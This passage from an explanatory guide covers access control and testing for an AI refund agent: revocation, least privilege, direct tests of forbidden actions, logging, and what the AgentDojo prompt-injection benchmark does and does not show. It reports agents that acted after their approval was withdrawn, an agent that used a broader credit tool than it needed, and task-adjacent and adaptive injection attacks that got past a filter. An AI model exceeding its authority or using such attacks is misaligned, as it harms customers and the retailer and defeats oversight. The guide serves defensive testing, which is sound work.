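| The server revokes the agent's token | Services may complete requests they have already accepted, or accept other tokens derived from it |

All three signs can be present while a queued refund is still pending. In Zhu and Wang's small test suite, a scheduled action still went through when the controller only cancelled the task, and when the system withdrew the permission centrally but the receiving service did not enforce the withdrawal. The action failed once the receiving service also enforced the withdrawal.

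The refund agent's emergency brake should therefore work in several places:

1. The authorisation server stops issuing tokens to the agent.
2. The refund, order and mail services refuse its requests, including queued ones.
3. The retailer's platform ends the agent's program and those of its sub-agents.
4. Staff check every request whose outcome is unknown.

Staff should describe the outcome as undetermined until they finish the last step. Zhu and Wang's system does the same when evidence is missing, and it never treats a timeout as proof that an agent has stopped.

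How quickly access is withdrawn also matters. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a system that checks a stop switch each time it authorises an action, so the switch takes effect at the next action instead of when a credential expires. Every request has to wait for this check, so the check must be fast.

### Who answers for the agent

Someone has to decide when to suspend an agent's access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends a registration record for each agent that includes its owner and operator. It also distinguishes suspending an agent from retiring it, and recommends keeping the audit records in both cases. A supervisor who notices unusual refunds overnight can then suspend the agent and decide later whether to retire it, with the evidence preserved.

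At the retailer, the head of support owns the refund agent, but someone on each shift needs the authority to stop it. The owner should review the agent's permissions whenever its model, instructions or tools change.

Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security vendor, told Zorz in an interview that financial regulators are ahead of others in asking who is accountable. He points to the UK's senior managers regime, which makes individual executives answerable for parts of a financial firm, and to APRA, Australia's regulator for banks and insurers. He says both expect a named person to be accountable for what AI does, and that a company can't pass this responsibility to its software supplier. This is a vendor's summary, so a bank should check the regulators' own requirements before it names that person.

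### Why a clean run proves little

Suppose the retailer watches the refund agent handle 300 requests and finds no violations. The agent's gateway enforces the task policy, but nobody has removed the old support role from the agent's account. All 300 requests go through the gateway, so the role has no effect on them. A hijacked agent that bypassed the gateway could still use that role to read all 2 million customer records.

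Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may not use its excess permissions in ordinary runs, and that these runs may also not include the timeouts and simultaneous requests that cause shared limits to fail. A company therefore has to test what the agent could do, in addition to observing its ordinary runs.

### Four tests for the refund agent

**Compare the permissions granted with those used.** The retailer compares its inventory of the agent's permissions with 30 days of logs:

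| Permission | Granted | Used in 30 days | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer records | 2 million | 12,000 | Limit to the customer on the ticket |
| Pay refunds | Up to $500 | Largest was $310 | Limit to the value of the order |
| Change delivery addresses | Any customer | Never | Remove |
| Credit accounts directly | Any customer | Three times | Remove, except for product recalls |

The agent used direct credits only when the refund service timed out, and in those cases it chose a more powerful tool than it needed. Use alone therefore doesn't justify a permission. An unused permission may still be needed, because a 30-day period may not include a recall. The retailer can grant the permission needed for a recall when one begins.

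**Attempt forbidden actions directly.** Testers should use the agent's credentials without involving the language model, since a model that declines a request may hide a service that would have accepted it. They should work with invented customers in a test system that has the same permissions as the real one. With a token for a $40 refund on order 58213, they could try to:

- refund $40.01, or refund a different order;
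- pay the same refund twice, including with two simultaneous requests;
- read another customer's record;
- use the token after it expires, or without the agent's private key;
- bypass the gateway and contact the refund service or payment database directly.

All of these attempts should fail, but a valid $40 refund should succeed. Without the valid refund, a broken service that rejected every request would pass the test. Testers also need to inspect the payment records, because a service could pay a refund and then return an error.

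Testers withdraw an approval before the agent starts, while its request is in the queue, and after the service has sent a payment. Each time, they measure how long the service keeps accepting the agent's actions after the withdrawal. They should not tell the agent that the approval has been withdrawn. In a study of five models, Santos-Grueiro found that prompt notice of a withdrawal prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by three of them, and fewer by the other two. Without notice, all five usually went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change. The service therefore has to refuse the action itself, because the agent might not check whether its approval still stands.

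**Trace actions through the logs.** Testers pick 20 payments from the bank's records and try to find the user, agent and task behind each one. A useful log entry for the kettle refund would look like this:

```
time       10:04:31
user       employee 2716
agent      agents/refunds
task       complaint about order 58213
authority  task policy, version 1
action     refund $40 to original card
decision   allowed
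outcome    confirmed by bank at 10:04:33
```

The forbidden attempts from the second test should also appear in the log, marked as refused. Testers should start from the bank's records because searching the log can't reveal a payment that nobody logged. They should also try to edit or delete an entry with the agent's credentials. Nadella's principles call for "tamper-proof human readable evidence" of every meaningful action, which an agent with write access to its own log can't provide.

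### What AgentDojo measures

These tests check the systems around the model, whereas AgentDojo, the benchmark used in the Progent and Fides tests, mainly measures the model's own resistance to hidden instructions. According to *SecOPD* (2026), it uses 949 pairs of user tasks and attacks and reports how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it does so during an attack, and how often the attack succeeds. An agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) explains that AgentDojo determines whether an attack succeeded from the agent's tool calls and the final state of the simulated environment.

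Current models do well on the standard attacks. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in AgentDojo with no extra defences. They also wrote attacks that stay close to the user's task. For example, when the user wants to schedule a recurring payment of 50, a standard attack might try to change the user's password, while a closer attack would try to move the payment by a day or raise it to 51.

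| Model | Standard attack, one try | Standard attack, three tries | Task-related error, three tries | Task-related harm, three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7% | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
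| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |

In the figures for three tries, a case counts as a success if at least one try succeeded. The comparison isn't exact, because Gong and colleagues judged most of the closer attacks by the agent's tool calls and the standard ones by AgentDojo's own checks. Still, the gap is large enough to matter for refunds, because a customer who wants $60 for a $40 kettle is asking for something close to the agent's normal work.

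Testing with fixed attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro with a filter called PIGuard. No standard attack succeeded, but attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded 8.2% of the time, and 13.2% in banking. When there was no attack, the filter also cut the share of tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

A score of zero can have other causes. *Render Before Reading* (2026) notes that AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the agent achieves the attacker's exact goal, so an attempt to send money with one wrong detail counts as a failed attack. In that study, no attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default prompt, but the model often held off on financial actions whose details were unclear. The researchers used another prompt that told it to act without asking for clarification.

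Zhou and Zhang consider AgentDojo a starting point for testing access control. They want benchmarks that also change an agent's permissions during a task and check for excess permissions the agent never used. A good AgentDojo score can help the retailer choose a model, but it doesn't show whether the refund service would reject a $60 refund.

### What 300 clean trials can establish

Suppose testers run the whole refund system on 300 independent trials and find no violations. The highest violation rate consistent with this result at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that solves:

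(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

If the true rate were 1%, the testers would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no violations. With 400 requests a day, a 1% rate would mean about four violations a day.

For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of clean trials closely approximates the upper limit on the violation rate. To show with the same confidence that the agent averages no more than one violation a day, the retailer would need about 1,200 clean trials. For one a month, it would need about 36,000.

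The daily figure holds only if the trials resemble the retailer's real requests. If all 300 were attacks, the 1% would be the share of attacks that succeed, and the daily number would depend on how many customers tried an attack. The retailer would also learn much less from thirty slightly different versions of each of ten attacks than from 300 unrelated attacks.

Direct tests of the refund service don't need such large samples. A model may respond differently each time, but code that compares an amount with a limit should give the same answer for the same values. A few attempts just above and below the limit, and a code review, can therefore reveal more about that limit than thousands of conversations with the agent.

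### A list for judging a deployment

| Question | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Who answers for the agent, and who can stop it now? | A registration record with a named owner, and a rota of people with authority to stop the agent |
| What can the agent reach? | A list taken from each system's permission settings, including any keys the agent can find |
| Does it have its own identity? | An account or certificate that no person or other agent uses |
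| Are its credentials narrow and short-lived? | A sample token with the user, agent, service, task limits and expiry time, and a failed attempt to use a copy without the agent's key |
| Does it need all its permissions? | A 30-day comparison of access granted and used, with a reason for every permission kept |
| Do the services enforce the limits? | Refusals of forbidden requests that testers sent directly, and a successful permitted request |
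| Do shared limits hold? | One payment after simultaneous requests, and one after a retry |
| Can private data leave? | Blocked attempts to send one customer's data to another, and a named authority for each exception |
| Do human approvals catch errors? | The share of planted errors that reviewers reject during normal work |
| Does withdrawal work? | Tests at each state of an action, with the longest delay before the agent's last accepted action |
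| Can staff reconstruct what happened? | Payments traced from the bank's records to a user, agent and task, in a log the agent can't change |
| Does the agent resist hidden instructions? | Results for adaptive and task-related attacks, with the number of independent trials and the highest rate they allow |
| Can it still do its job? | The share of legitimate requests that the controls wrongly block |
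| Are the results current? | Test dates later than the last change to the model, instructions, tools or permissions |
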